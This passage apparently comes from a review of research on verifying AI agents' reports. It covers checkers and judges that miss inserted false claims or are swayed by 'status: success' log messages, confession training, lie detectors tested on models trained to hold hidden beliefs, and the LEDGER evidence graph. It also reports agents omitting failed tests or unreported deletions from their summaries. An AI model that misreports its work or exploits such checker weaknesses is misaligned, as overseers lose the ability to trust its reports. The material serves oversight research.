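The step-checking model missed most false claims in the reply, however. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added one of four false sentences to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." The model caught nine. It caught all eight runs with a sentence about a voucher, but only one of the 42 runs with the other three sentences. In 11 of its misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. These results come from one small model and four sentences, but they show why a checker should start from the claims in the report.

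A log can also mislead a judge. In *Don't Read the Log* (2026), a judge assessed an agent's video clips with access to both the images and the log. It accepted 72% of failed clips when the log contained only the agent's plan and the message "status: success". That message showed that the video tool had run, not that the clip matched the request. Adding a weaker model's verdict to the log raised a stronger judge's acceptance of failed clips from 25% to 69%. Checkers therefore need to separate direct evidence of a result from other claims in the log.

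### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way to train models to report their own misbehaviour. After its main answer, the model writes a separate "confession", and an LLM judge rewards the model for the confession's honesty. This reward doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, so admitting a fault doesn't lower it. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the method achieved low false-negative rates, meaning the models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved.

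The training tasks didn't specifically encourage dishonesty, so the models might have confessed honestly if asked, even without the training, which makes it hard to tell how much the training added. A confession may add less information when it is in the same response as the report. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) prompted a model without this training to fill in a structured account of its work alongside its answer, and the account repeated what the answer said.

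Tests also need to measure false positives, because a model that confessed after every answer would never miss a fault. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving asked ordinary models about faults that other models had been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to each of four faults in 17.5% to 20% of questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. One of the faults was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do, so a few of these admissions may have been accurate.

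A model can confess only to faults it detects. If a main agent passes on a subagent's false claim without detecting the error, its confession may be honest and still list no faults. Confessions are most useful for faults that leave evidence in the model's context, such as omitting a failed test from its report.

Detectors that examine a model's internal activity might work without its cooperation. Cooney and colleagues tested these and other lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted their statements. Detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. A judge that read the chain of thought averaged 82% accuracy across lies and truthful statements, partly because the researchers had chosen beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought. They conclude that current lie detectors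 can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Evidence graphs and missing actions

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system meant to make agents' reports easier for people to check. The system records a session while the agent works, then builds a graph that links the agent's claims to evidence. The lowest layer of the graph preserves the messages, tool calls and outputs. A language model groups these into pieces of work, such as a command and its result, and then into phases, such as inspection or testing. Labelled links show, for example, that a command produced a file, that a test checked it, or that a result supports a claim.

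In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handled missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final report mentioned only one passing run, but the graph showed reviewers which test covered which part of the function.

Kim and colleagues present two such examples but no detection rates, so it isn't known how many false claims a reviewer would catch this way or how much time the reviewer would save. The model that builds the graph can also group records wrongly or link a claim to evidence that doesn't support it. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and describe the graph as an aid rather than a source of truth.

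The records may also have gaps. LEDGER collects events through hooks, points where the agent's software passes information to another program, and these may miss some kinds of tool use. It also copies the full transcript to fill such gaps, but the graph can't include an action that appears in neither source. A true claim about that action could then look unsupported, as in the audits of deep research agents, and a false claim that the agent had changed nothing else would look correct.

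Even with a complete log, a checker that starts from the report can miss what the report leaves out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that sessions had a median of 59 actions, while reports had a median of four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Most omissions are harmless, since readers rarely need a list of every file an agent opened. But 1,148 of the 355,942 actions in the sessions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. To catch an unreported deletion, a checker would also have to find deletions in the log and see whether the report mentions them.
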